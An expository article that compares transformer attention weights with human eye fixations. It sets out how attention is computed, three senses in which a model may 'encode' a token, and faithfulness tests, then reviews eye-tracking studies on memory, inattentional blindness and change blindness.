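# Whether attention weights show what a model has encoded: a comparison with eye fixation and memory in people

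## Eye fixations, attention weights and what "encoded" can mean

Eye tracking records where a person looks. In machine learning, attention is an operation that lets a neural network draw on different parts of its input in different proportions. Researchers often plot both as heatmaps. A gaze heatmap puts warm colours over the parts of a picture where people's eyes rested. An attention heatmap shades the words of a sentence by their attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much one position in the network draws on another.

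The attention mechanism resembles eye fixation by design. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) traces it to the intuition that people build up a scene by focusing on its relevant parts at different times. After the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, appeared in 2017, researchers began to plot its attention weights to study its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that critics soon disputed whether the plots explained anything. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) says the plots were appealing because attention weights form an explicit map from word to word that resembles human reading, whereas the internal states of earlier networks were opaque.

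We can't safely conclude from a heatmap of someone's eye fixations that they took in the bright parts and missed the dark ones. People often look straight at something and cannot report it afterwards. The most famous example is a person in a gorilla suit who walks through a ball game. Whether the same conclusion is any safer for a heatmap of a transformer's attention weights depends on how each heatmap is produced and on what "took in", or "encoded", means.

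### What an eye tracker records

People move their eyes because only the fovea, a small central patch of the retina, gives sharp detail. They make roughly three eye movements a second, according to *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search*. The fast jumps are called saccades, and the pauses between them are called fixations. A fixation typically lasts 200 to 300 milliseconds and a saccade 30 to 70 milliseconds (Laborde, Roques and colleagues, 2025, *Vision toolkit part 2. features and metrics for assessing oculomotor signal*). The visual system suppresses new input during a saccade, which is why *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* (Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2024) describes fixations as the periods of interest for visual processing.

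Fixations are inferred from eye-tracking data rather than measured directly. In the most common type of tracker, a camera films the eye and software estimates the direction of gaze from the image of the pupil. An algorithm then divides the resulting series of coordinates into events. The simplest method sets a speed limit and assigns samples above it to saccades and samples below it to fixations. Another method looks for runs of samples that stay close together. Laborde and colleagues report that on still pictures the speed-limit method agrees with human coders at a kappa of about 0.65 to 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and that it does much worse on moving scenes. For *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?*, Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues (2018) surveyed 124 eye-movement researchers and found a wide variety of definitions of both terms, so what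 the algorithms are meant to detect is itself somewhat vague.

To measure how long someone looks at each object in a picture, researchers draw areas of interest, such as one around each face, and add up the time that gaze spends in each to get the dwell time. Some researchers, including Laborde and colleagues, use "dwell time" for a single visit and "total dwell time" for the sum. The result depends on how the areas are drawn, because an outline that is too tight misses fixations that belong to the object and one that is too loose includes fixations on its neighbours. Most heatmaps also leave out the order of fixations, so a bright spot may come from one long look or several short visits.

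Dwell time is ambiguous in another way. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* that people look longer at things they like and at things that are hard to make out. A long dwell may therefore mean that a person took in a great deal, or that they struggled to take anything in.

A person's gaze and attention can also be in different places. Overt attention moves with the eyes, while covert attention shifts without them. Hermann von Helmholtz probably made the first systematic study of covert attention in the nineteenth century, when he kept his eyes on a pinhole in a darkened room and found that he could attend to a region away from it. *Imaging the spatiotemporal dynamics of covert attention with a pupillometric probing paradigm* gives an everyday example of a person staring at one object while attending to something off to the side. How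 much this matters in practice is debatable. The reading researcher Keith Rayner, whom Hooge and colleagues quote, held that in the tasks he discussed gaze and attention mostly coincide, or that attention only moves ahead to where the eyes will land next. But the gaze record does not show covert attention directly, so researchers have to infer it from reaction times, slight bends in saccades or tiny movements within a fixation.

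Readers' attention can also leave the text altogether while their eyes keep moving across it. Hooge and colleagues describe an experiment in which Reichle and colleagues had four people read a whole novel on a screen. The readers pressed a button when they caught their minds wandering, and the computer occasionally asked whether they had been. In normal reading, people's eyes rest longer on rare words than on common ones. Just before a lapse was caught, this difference vanished, so the processing of the words was no longer guiding the eyes. Fixations in those moments were, if anything, longer than usual. Four readers is a small sample, but Foulsham and colleagues found the same loss of the word-frequency effect with single sentences. Schad and colleagues, who detected lapses by readers' failure to spot errors planted in the text, found that the effect weakened and fixations did not lengthen.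 They concluded that attention withdraws from the text by degrees. In all three studies, dwell time alone would be a poor measure of how much of the text the reader had processed.

### From looking to reporting

Several steps separate a fixation from a correct answer in a memory test, and a person can fail at each. In *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) sort these failures using the example of a driver who changes lanes into a motorcyclist. Some are failures of perception. The driver may have looked too far from the motorcycle to see more than a smudge. The driver's visual system may have processed the motorcycle without producing any conscious experience of it. Or it may not have registered the motorcycle at all, as happens with a change during a saccade.

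The remaining failures come after perception. The driver may have seen the motorcycle without noticing it, as people overlook lost keys in plain view, though Nartker and colleagues acknowledge that it is controversial whether anyone can consciously see something without noticing it in some way. The driver may have noticed the motorcycle and then lost it from memory as later fixations interfered. Or the driver may retain some trace of it in memory but lack the confidence to act on it or report it.

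That gives a rough sequence of looking, noticing, retaining and reporting. A gaze record covers the first step, and a memory test checks the last, where people's answers depend on their caution as well as their memory. People can look at something normally and still fail to notice or retain it. *Eye Movements Actively Reinstate Spatiotemporal Mnemonic Content*, a review by Wynn, Shen and Ryan, cites findings that people who make more fixations on pictures recognise them better later, and that this link is absent in people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus and connected regions, although they still look over the pictures.

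### What a transformer computes

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models that accept images cut them into patches and treat each patch as a token. Most language models of this design learn by next-token prediction, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as predicting which token is most likely to follow the ones so far. Given the text "Marta parked in Lyon and flew to Oslo. Her car is in", a competent model will give a high probability to "Lyon".

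*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps that lead there. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given position and layer is called the hidden state. In each layer, an attention block computes an update and adds it to the hidden state, and a feed-forward block, which handles each position separately, adds another. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position (here the second "in") into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

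Information moves between positions only in the attention blocks. Each block contains several attention heads that run in parallel. From the hidden state at every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a shorter vector. To update position $i$, the head multiplies the query there with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, which yields a score for each, and then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

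$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, sums the results, applies a linear map, and adds the output to the hidden state at position $i$.

Suppose the head at the final "in" can attend to only three tokens, and that "Lyon" scores 2, "Oslo" 1 and "parked" 0. Softmax takes the exponentials of these scores, $e^2 \approx 7.39$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^0 = 1$, which add up to 11.11. It then divides each one by the total, which gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's sum is then 0.67 times the value vector of "Lyon", plus 0.24 times that of "Oslo", plus 0.09 times that of "parked".

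Weights of this kind are relative. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 lowers the weight on "Lyon" from 0.67 to 0.40, although "Lyon" matches the query as well as before. The weights at each position add up to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. (Gaze has a similar constraint, since open eyes always point at something.) A weight also only scales a value vector. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) likewise describes the value vector as carrying the content and the match between query and key as setting its relative contribution. Value vectors differ in length and direction, so a token with 0.67 of the weight need not have 0.67 of the effect.

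A transformer also produces many sets of attention weights, one for each head, whereas a person's gaze follows a single path. BERT, an older and fairly small transformer used in many interpretability studies, has 144 heads across its layers. Each head can attend forwards as well as backwards, so a ten-token sentence produces 100 weights per head, or 14,400 in all. A single heatmap therefore shows either one chosen head or an average over many.

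When a model writes text token by token, the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The model computes a query for each new token and compares it with all the keys in the cache. In the standard design, the cache keeps an entry for every earlier token, however little weight that token has received.

### Three senses of "encoded"

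Someone who says that the model encoded "Lyon" could mean any of three things.

They could mean that the vectors at the position of "Lyon" store the information. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property, such as which city a passage names, from hidden states. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of such work between 2016 and 2019 that found many kinds of information in the internal states of networks. They add that researchers must consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information. A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses.

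"Encoded" could mean that an attention head has copied the information into the hidden state at another position, such as the final "in". According to *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, when the parameters are fixed, a later layer as a whole cannot contain information about the next token that the earlier layer as a whole lacked. The amount at a single position can still grow, because attention gathers information from other positions, and later layers can make that information easier to extract.

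Or they could mean that the model uses the information, so that it affects the output. The researcher can test this by replacing "Lyon" with "Turin". If the answer changes to "Turin", the model used the word. Information can reach the final position without affecting the output if nothing in the later layers responds to it.

All three senses concern what a model takes from its input text. They don't cover facts that the model learned in training and holds in its parameters, such as the fact that Lyon is a city in France.

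The human stages correspond only loosely to these senses. Storage is closest to retaining, since in both cases the information is there whether or not anyone retrieves it. Passing on resembles noticing, since both make information available to processing elsewhere. Use is closest to reporting. But the order differs, because a person ordinarily has to look at a thing and notice it before retaining it, while in a transformer each token's vector contains the token's identity before any head computes a weight. The identity of "Lyon" is also as clear as that of every other token, with no equivalent of the blur at the edge of human vision.

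In today's chat models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden states at "Lyon" depend only on the tokens up to and including "Lyon". The weight that the final "in" puts on "Lyon" therefore cannot change what those hidden states hold. A high weight may still be a clue to what they hold, because the key comes from the hidden state and something in it must have matched the query. A low weight is a much weaker clue, since the head may have been matching on some other property.

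### Faithfulness, and the question about weights

Most of the published dispute about attention weights uses another term, faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. An attention heatmap that highlights "Lyon" is certainly plausible. To show that an interpretation can be useful and plausible without being faithful, they imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could trust the answer when the highlights looked sensible, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached that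 answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a set of testable claims about which parts of the input mattered more. The comprehensiveness test erases the highlighted words and checks whether the prediction changes. The sufficiency test keeps only those words and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The two tests can disagree. If a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", a heatmap that highlights only "superb" may pass the sufficiency test but fail the comprehensiveness test, because "wonderful" is enough to keep the prediction positive when "superb" is erased. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in different orders. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful on every input, and they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of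 classifying methods as faithful or unfaithful.

Faithfulness concerns the model's output, so it bears on use rather than on the other two senses of "encoded". An attention weight could explain the model's answer poorly and still be a good sign that a head had copied something from one position to another. Some of the disagreement over attention may arise because people have different senses in mind.

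We therefore need to ask for which of the three senses, if any, a high attention weight is good evidence, and whether a low weight is evidence of absence. Answering the first question does not settle the second. Suppose that, at some head, 30% of the tokens a model uses receive a high weight, against 1% of the tokens it does not use. A high weight is then strong evidence that the model uses a token, because it multiplies the odds of use by 30. A low weight is only weak evidence against use, because it multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. With gaze, a missing fixation may well be more informative about fine detail than a fixation is, because an eye that never lands near a motorcycle cannot resolve it, while an eye that does land there guarantees very little.

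## Studies of how well looking predicts memory

Psychologists study how well looking predicts memory by recording people's eye movements while they view a series of pictures, then testing their memory of the pictures. People usually look more at the pictures they later remember than at the ones they forget. But the relation is often weak and depends on what the memory test requires, and recent studies disagree about whether long fixations predict better or worse memory.

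### Loftus's three experiments

The method goes back at least to Loftus's *Eye Fixations and Recognition Memory for Pictures* (1972), which reports three experiments with 38 Stanford students, all women. Each student looked at 180 colour photographs, many of houses, countryside or water. She then saw 360 photographs, half of them new, and said "yes" to those she recognised. Loftus compared her answers with the number of fixations she had made on each photograph.

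In the first experiment, ten students saw pairs of photographs for three seconds each and could look wherever they liked. Each photograph was worth one, five or nine points, which Loftus converted into a small cash payment for correct answers. The students looked more at the photographs worth more points and recognised more of them. Overall, they recognised 69% of the photographs they had fixated eight or more times and 39% of those they had not fixated at all. They also wrongly said they recognised about 31% of the new photographs, so 39% is only slightly better than guessing.

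Loftus compared photographs that students had fixated the same number of times. The photographs' value made no difference to recognition. Students recognised 64% of the photographs they had looked at for longer and 61% of the others, which is not a reliable difference.

The second experiment controlled viewing time directly, with exposures from 0.3 to 5 seconds. Among photographs shown for five seconds, students recognised 71% of those with fewer than 11 fixations and 93% of those with more than 16. But they recognised photographs with 10 to 12 fixations about equally often whether they had seen them for three seconds (77%) or five (76%). Loftus concluded that longer exposure helps because it allows more fixations. He speculated that each fixation adds a chunk of information to memory fairly quickly, so prolonging it adds little.

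In the same experiment, Loftus told the students to look at only one photograph of each pair and led them to believe that the test would cover only those. They had no memory for the neighbouring photographs, even after five seconds. The students in the first experiment, however, had shown slight memory for photographs they never fixated. Loftus attributes this to their expecting a test on everything, which gave them a reason to attend to the neighbour without moving their eyes. If he is right, some of what they remembered came in through covert attention, which his camera could not record.

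Memory for locations may depend even less on fixation. *On-item fixations during serial encoding do not affect spatial working memory* (2019) reports that fixating items shown in a series did not affect people's memory for where the items had appeared. People fixated the first item 80% of the time and the fifth only 47%.

Loftus also asked students who recognised a photograph whether they remembered a particular object in it, such as a fire hydrant. In 250 cases, the remembered object was small and distinct enough to check against the gaze record. The students had fixated the object in every case, and by their second fixation in 86% of them. So people probably need to fixate a small object to remember it in this way. But the analysis included only remembered objects, so it doesn't show how many objects the students fixated and forgot.

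The third experiment separated fixations from memory most clearly. Eight students viewed some photographs normally and others while counting backwards by threes.

| Viewing condition | Average fixations per photograph | Photographs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, 2 seconds | 5.76 | 67% |
| Normal, 3 seconds | 8.01 | 76% |
| Counting, 3 seconds | 5.10 | 52% |
| Counting, 5 seconds | 6.75 | 55% |

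Students who counted while viewing photographs for five seconds made more fixations than students who looked normally for two seconds, but remembered less. With three-second exposures, counting lowered recognition by 24 percentage points. Among photographs with equal numbers of fixations, the gap was still about 16 points, so the lower fixation count explains only about a third of the 24-point drop.

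Loftus offered two explanations for the rest. Counting may have stopped the students from putting the pictures into words or led them to look at uninformative parts. He could not check the second explanation, because the students' heads moved as they counted. Either way, the memories were less specific. When students correctly recognised a photograph they had seen while counting, they could name a particular thing in it 20% to 32% of the time, compared with 51% to 62% after normal viewing.

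### Whether looking causes the memory

People may look around some photographs more, and also remember them better, because those photographs are more interesting. Loftus thought his first experiment was evidence against this explanation, because the points had partly controlled where the students looked. But he acknowledged that only an experiment that controlled the number of fixations could rule it out.

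Researchers can control looking by stopping people from moving their eyes. Liu, Rosenbaum and Ryan (2020), in *Restricting Visual Exploration Directly Impedes Neural Activity, Functional Connectivity, and Memory*, showed pictures to 36 young adults in a brain scanner, for four seconds each. Participants could look around the picture freely if a green cross came before it, but had to keep their eyes where the cross had been if the cross was red. They were told to take in as much as possible in both cases. About an hour later, they recognised more of the scenes they had explored freely than of those they had viewed without moving their eyes. Activity in the hippocampus, a brain region critical for memory, had also been higher during free viewing.

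Keeping one's eyes still takes some effort, and that effort might have harmed memory much as counting did. Liu and colleagues also tested scenes scrambled into coloured tiles, and holding the gaze still made no significant difference to memory for those. If the effort were the cause, memory for the tiles should have got worse too. This is only partial evidence against that explanation, because memory for the tiles was worse to begin with and had less room to fall. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the number of fixations from the effect of what they land on, since a person who stares at one spot sees the rest of the scene only through blurred peripheral vision.

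Fehlmann, Coynel and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Exploration at Higher Fixation Frequency Increases Subsequent Memory Recall*, tried to separate the two. They first ran a correlational study in which 967 people looked at 72 photographs for 2.5 seconds each and later had to describe as many as they could in a surprise test of free recall, which is harder than recognition. Of these people, 709 had complete data. Those who made more fixations recalled more, but the number of fixations explained only 1.1% of the variation in recall, and the number on the informative parts of the pictures explained 2.1%.

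Loftus asked whether a student better remembers the pictures she fixates more, whereas these percentages come from Fehlmann and colleagues' test of whether people who make more fixations remember more than other people do. Fehlmann and colleagues point out that a good memory might lead people to explore pictures more, rather than more exploration improving memory.

They therefore ran an experiment in which 64 new participants followed a moving circle around each photograph with their eyes. Depending on the condition, the circle stopped once at each informative area, twice at each informative area, or mostly at uninformative areas. The stops totaled seven seconds in every condition. Out of 18 photographs per condition, people recalled an average of 4.19 after one stop at each informative area, 4.97 after two, and 3.25 when the stops were mostly at uninformative areas. Compared with one stop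 at each informative area, doubling the stops raised recall by 19%, and moving most of them to uninformative areas lowered it by 22%.

This is the best evidence that fixations themselves improve memory. But the second round of stops repeated the first, so the benefit may come from seeing each area again after a gap. The circle also rested for about 1.6 seconds per stop in the slower conditions and 0.7 seconds in the faster one. Both are much longer than an ordinary fixation, so the result is weak evidence on whether a fixation of 200 milliseconds helps memory as much as one of 400.

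### Where more fixations do not help

Two years after Loftus, Tversky (1974) found the opposite relation in *Eye fixations in prediction of recognition and recall*. She showed 28 people line drawings of familiar objects, each with its name underneath, for two seconds. Half expected to recall the names, and the rest expected to pick out each drawing from a pair with a very similar one, such as the same tent with a different detail. Everyone then took both tests. People did slightly worse on drawings they had fixated more often, with average correlations of −0.10 for recall and −0.07 for recognition. More fixations on the printed name were associated with better recall (+0.13).

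Tversky's explanation is that when viewing time is fixed at two seconds, fewer fixations means longer ones, and each longer fixation may yield more detail. Her recognition test required detail because the wrong answers closely resembled the right ones. Loftus's photographs were easy to tell apart, so skimming them would have been enough. Another possibility is that, because people made fewer than six fixations per slide, looking at the name left less time for the drawing. The negative correlation with recall may therefore partly reflect the positive correlation for names. The total number of fixations on a slide predicted neither test.

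Her other result is at least as relevant to what gaze can show. The test people were told to expect affected what they stored but barely affected how many fixations they made. Those who expected the recall test recalled 59% of the names, against 41% for the others, and those who expected the recognition test recognised 87% of the drawings, against 66%. The two groups averaged 3.81 and 3.90 fixations per drawing.

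Memory for which things went together is also hard to predict from gaze. A conference abstract by Dudarev, Enns and colleagues (2026), *Eye movements at encoding predict episodic memory in distinct ways*, notes that fixations predict memory for single items, but predict it weakly or not at all for arbitrary pairings. In *Saccades track visual associative memory processes with precision and sensitivity* (2025), people saw pairs of objects for one second and moved their eyes equally often over the pairs they later remembered and those they forgot. Eye movements between paired items may be a better measure than fixations on either one. Dudarev and colleagues found that such movements predicted memory for pairings in pictures where people's expressions and postures mattered, but not in other pictures.

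In some studies, the layout of fixations has predicted memory better than their number. Sharot, Davidson and colleagues (2008), in *Eye Movements Predict Recollective Experience*, asked people whether they remembered seeing a photograph or just knew that they had. People had made about as many fixations on the photographs they remembered as on the ones they just knew, but those fixations had been closer together. Ramey, Henderson and Yonelinas (2020), in *The spatial distribution of attention predicts familiarity strength during encoding and retrieval*, found that the layout of gaze also predicts the vaguer sense of familiarity, although earlier evidence had suggested that attention matters mainly for conscious recollection.

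With text, the same amount of looking can go with good or bad memory. Mézière, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Using Eye Movements From a "Read-Only" Task to Predict Text Comprehension*, describe a study by Hyönä and colleagues that sorted 48 students by how they read. Slow readers who went straight from start to finish tended to write the worst summaries, while slow readers who went back to the headings wrote the best. Results for fixation length conflict here too. Southwell and colleagues found that more and shorter fixations went with better answers to multiple-choice questions. Inhoff and colleagues found higher scores among readers who made longer fixations and looked back more, though only the looking back mattered.

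Mézière and colleagues had 62 adults read short stories and retell some of them. On average, the retellings contained about 28% of the content. Eye movements on the retold stories helped predict who would do well, but so did the same people's eye movements on stories they didn't have to retell, and in much the same way. A person's gaze on one story can't show what they stored from another, so at least part of the prediction must come from something stable about the reader, such as skill.

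### Whether long fixations are a good sign

Two studies published in May 2026 seem to disagree about whether long fixations go with better or worse memory.

In *Face memory is shaped more by fixation durations and sequences* (Chen, Hurst and Itier, 2026), 108 people looked at faces and later judged which ones they had seen. Longer fixations during the study phase predicted lower odds of recognising the face. The part of the face people looked at did not predict recognition.

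Sulewski, Amme and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation duration on natural scenes is explained by memory encoding*, recorded the eye movements and brain activity of five people as each explored 4,080 scenes for four seconds per scene. After a random quarter of the scenes, the participant described what they had seen. Fixations lasted an average of 293 milliseconds on things the participant went on to mention, compared with 269 milliseconds both on things that only other participants mentioned and on things that nobody mentioned. The extra time therefore seems to reflect what the individual went on to report, not just how noticeable the thing was.

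The study also tested whether people look longer at things that are hard to recognise. The researchers ran each fixated patch through an image-recognition network and used the network's uncertainty as a measure of difficulty. People looked at the difficult patches for slightly less time. Brain activity in visual areas also settled at about the same moment in short and long fixations, though it would be expected to settle later in long ones if people were prolonging them to finish recognising the patch. A second network, trained to estimate how memorable images are to people, gave higher scores to the patches that people looked at for longer.

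The evidence against the difficulty explanation is fairly strong for scenes like these. The evidence for memory is less direct, because Sulewski and colleagues gave no delayed memory test. Participants gave their descriptions within seconds, and people describe what they consider important as well as what they remember. The memorability scores are predictions about people in general, not records of what these five participants remembered. Sulewski and colleagues also found that long fixations came with stronger coupling between slow and fast brain rhythms, a pattern that earlier work links to memory. But they report significant differences between long and short fixations only in frontal and visual regions, not in the hippocampus.

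The difference between faces and scenes doesn't seem to explain why the two studies disagree. *Eye and head movements while encoding and recognizing panoramic scenes* (2023) used scenes, yet its results were broadly similar to those of the face study. People made more fixations on the panoramas they later recognised, and marginally shorter ones. Tversky's explanation doesn't help much either. Faces resemble one another, so by her reasoning long, detailed fixations should have helped people tell them apart.

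A more promising explanation is that the studies compare different things. Chen and colleagues asked which faces people remembered, whereas Sulewski and colleagues asked which parts of a scene people later mentioned. Suppose that someone looks at two pictures for three seconds each, making twelve fixations of 250 milliseconds on the first and eight of 375 milliseconds on the second. She may remember the first picture better because she explored more of it, but within each picture she may still have fixated longest on the things she later describes. Both findings would then be true, and we could not reliably use the mean fixation length for a picture to interpret a long fixation on one object. If each face stayed on screen for a fixed time, longer fixations in the face study also meant fewer of them. *Electrocortical and Physiological Correlates of Memory and Attention* (2026) is consistent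 with this explanation, since an exploratory analysis in it found that people made more fixations on faces they later remembered.

People may also look at something for longer because nothing else is worth looking at. In *Fixation durations on familiar items are longer due to attenuation of exploration* (2024), people made longer fixations on a familiar face when it appeared alone, but not when there were unfamiliar faces beside it. The difference in tests may matter too, since describing something immediately and recognising it later depend on different things. Testing memory for individual objects after a delay, and comparing the results with the fixations each object received, would help separate these explanations.

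### How much of the variation gaze accounts for

Few of these studies report how much of the variation in memory is explained by gaze. The figures they give are mostly small and not strictly comparable. The figures for Tversky in the table are the squares of her average correlations.

| What the study related | Variation in memory explained |
|---|---|
| A person's number of fixations and free recall of scenes (Fehlmann and colleagues) | 1.1% |
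| The same, for fixations on informative areas | 2.1% |
| One or two guided stops at each informative area | 3.6% |
| Guided stops at informative or uninformative areas | 6.3% |
| Fixations on a drawing and recall of its name (Tversky) | 1.0%, in the negative direction |
| Fixations on a printed name and recall of it | 1.7% |

Fehlmann and colleagues cite a higher figure, 11%, from an earlier study of face recognition by Olsen and colleagues. They suggest that their own figure may be lower partly because their scenes were varied, and people could recall some of them from a single feature.

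When Loftus showed students photographs for five seconds each, they recognised 71% of those in the group with the fewest fixations and 93% of those in the group with the most. If the two groups were equally large, knowing which group a photograph was in would explain about 8% of the variation in whether students recognised it. This is our estimate, as Loftus gives no such figure for individual photographs. It is probably too high, because it leaves out photographs with intermediate numbers of fixations.

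The figures reported for reading vary so much that they are hard to use. Mézière and colleagues cite an unpublished thesis in which eye movements explained between 15% and 86% of the variation in recall beyond what school grade or reading skill explained. They also describe an experiment by Copeland and colleagues with 39 students. When the students had seen the questions before or during reading, a neural network given their eye movements predicted with 79% to 89% accuracy whether they would answer correctly. When they saw the questions only after the text was gone, as in an ordinary memory test, the network's accuracy was 49%.

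Looking can matter to memory even when it explains only a small share of the variation. The 3.6% in the table and the 19% improvement in recall describe the same result. People differ greatly in memory and pictures differ greatly in how memorable they are, so even a useful change in gaze explains little of the total. Most of the studies also compare more looking with less, and seldom with none, although the difference is larger when the comparison is with none. Across Loftus's experiments, students said "yes" to photographs they had fixated once or twice about 15 percentage points more often than to new ones. With 16 or more fixations, the margin was about 52 points, so each fixation after the first two added only two or three points on average.

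## Studies of people who looked at something and did not report it

On average, people remember more of the pictures they look at more, but this does not show how often someone looks straight at a thing and fails to report it, or why. Road-safety researchers call such cases looked-but-failed-to-see errors, because drivers who have hit a motorcyclist or pedestrian often insist that they checked that spot. In *Normal blindness*, Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) apply the term to any failure to respond to something clearly visible and in front of one's eyes, including the typos that authors miss in their own papers. Inattentional blindness is a narrower term. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reserve it for failures to notice visible objects that people do not expect and do not need to find for their task.

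### A gorilla in a lung scan

In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of the chest for lung nodules, which are small, white and round and may be cancerous. A CT scan is a stack of thin slices through the body, and the radiologists could scroll through it. The researchers had inserted a dark picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into a few slices of the last scan. When asked afterwards, 20 of the 24 radiologists said they had not noticed it.

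Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at the gorilla, for an average of 547 milliseconds, or about two ordinary fixations. All 24 radiologists could see the gorilla when the researchers showed them the image after the experiment, so it was not hard to see. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that people without medical training did the same search and none of them noticed it. Four radiologists did, but that difference is too small to show much about whether expertise helps.

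Four people who noticed are also too few to show whether people who notice look for longer. *The effects of eye movements, age, and expertise on inattentional blindness* (Memmert, 2006) reports a better comparison. Children watched the original film of the ball game while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Those who noticed the gorilla and those who missed it both looked at it for about one second on average.

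One explanation is that the counting task kept everyone's looks at the gorilla short. Barnhart and Goldinger (2014), in *Blinded by magic*, point out that looking at the gorilla makes it harder to count passes, and that Memmert's noticers counted about as well as the others. The noticers may have glanced at the gorilla, noticed it and gone straight back to the ball. If so, gaze should be more informative when people have no competing task.

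Barnhart and Goldinger's own experiment supports this. Students watched a video of a magic trick in which a coin slid from under one napkin to another, in full view for about half a second, while the magician showed the inside of a cup to the camera. The students had nothing to count and only had to say afterwards where the coin was. Of the 33 who saw only this version, 18 got it wrong. In this experiment, students who noticed the coin slide did move their eyes differently from those who missed it.

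By contrast, Barnhart and Goldinger describe an earlier trick in which people could see an object without moving their eyes to it. Kuhn and Tatler had a magician drop a cigarette into his lap in front of 20 people, and two saw it fall. Nearly everyone had been looking at the same area, usually the magician's hand. When they watched the trick again, all of them saw the cigarette fall, but only four moved their eyes to it. For most of these people, gaze hardly changed between missing the cigarette and seeing it. Covert attention probably explains the difference. The cigarette was visible for only about 140 milliseconds, which is less time than people need to plan and make an eye movement.

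### Changes that people miss while fixating them

People also miss things they are actively looking for. O'Regan, Deubel and colleagues (2000), in *Picture Changes During Blinks*, told ten students that each of 48 photographs would change and asked them to press a button as soon as they saw the change. An object might vanish, move or change colour. The picture changed when the student blinked, so the blink hid the flicker that would normally have drawn attention to the change. Each further blink switched the picture between its two versions, until the student found the change or had blinked 15 times.

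When the students' eyes were within one degree of a change as it happened, they still missed it more than 40% of the time. One degree is about half the width of a thumb at arm's length. At distances of 2 to 10 degrees, they missed it about 90% of the time. They were therefore much more likely to spot a change when they were looking at it, with a chance of a little under six in ten rather than about one in ten. O'Regan and colleagues warn that this difference may exaggerate how much looking helps. Attention tends to pull the eyes with it, so the students may have been looking at a change because they were already attending to that part of the picture.

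The 40% figure is approximate. It describes single blinks, so a student who missed a change at one blink could still catch it at the next. It comes from only ten people, and O'Regan and colleagues had to discard 64 of their 480 records, some because the equipment had registered blinks that never happened.

Missing a change is also different from missing an object. In one photograph, a railing behind a man jumped up to the level of his eyes. To notice this, a student had to store the railing's original position and compare it with the new one. A student could have seen the railing clearly both times without comparing the two positions.

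O'Regan and colleagues' explanation is that people attend to some aspect of a scene, such as the man, and not to everything at the spot where they are looking. In support, they compared changes to things that most of a group of judges had mentioned when describing the picture with changes to things that none had mentioned. The students spotted slightly more of the changes to mentioned things when they were looking elsewhere, but the kind of change made no difference when they were looking right at it, perhaps because anything people choose to look at becomes interesting for a moment.

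### How someone can fixate an object and miss it

Wolfe and colleagues use a single sequence of steps to try to explain why people miss gorillas, typos and motorcycles. It starts with the area around the point of fixation in which a person could identify what they are looking for. Suppose someone is searching for a letter T among many Ls, and this area contains 17 letters. Even at 40 to 50 letters a second, the highest rate Wolfe and colleagues think anyone would propose, the person has time to identify only 8 to 12 letters in one fixation. At 20 letters a second, which Wolfe and colleagues consider more plausible, the person can identify only four or five. The person therefore selects only some of the letters for processing, although all of them are near enough to identify.

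People who know what their target looks like focus on things that resemble it. Radiologists look for small, white, round things, so their attention tends to shift away from a large, dark gorilla. Likewise, in the film of the ball game, viewers who count passes by the team in white miss the black gorilla more often than those who count passes by the team in black.

Once a person has selected an item, evidence about what it is builds up for several possibilities at once until one reaches its threshold. Someone looking at bread rolls gathers a lot of evidence for bread rolls, a little for rocks and almost none for a rabbit. Unlikely things have higher thresholds. This usually protects people from false alarms, but it also means they need more evidence to recognize a gorilla in a lung scan than to recognize a nodule.

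A timer runs while the evidence builds up. If nothing has reached its threshold when the time runs out, the person drops the item and selects another. Wolfe and colleagues argue that there must be such a limit, because people can process only a few items at once and would otherwise get stuck on those they could not identify. A separate timer ends the whole search.

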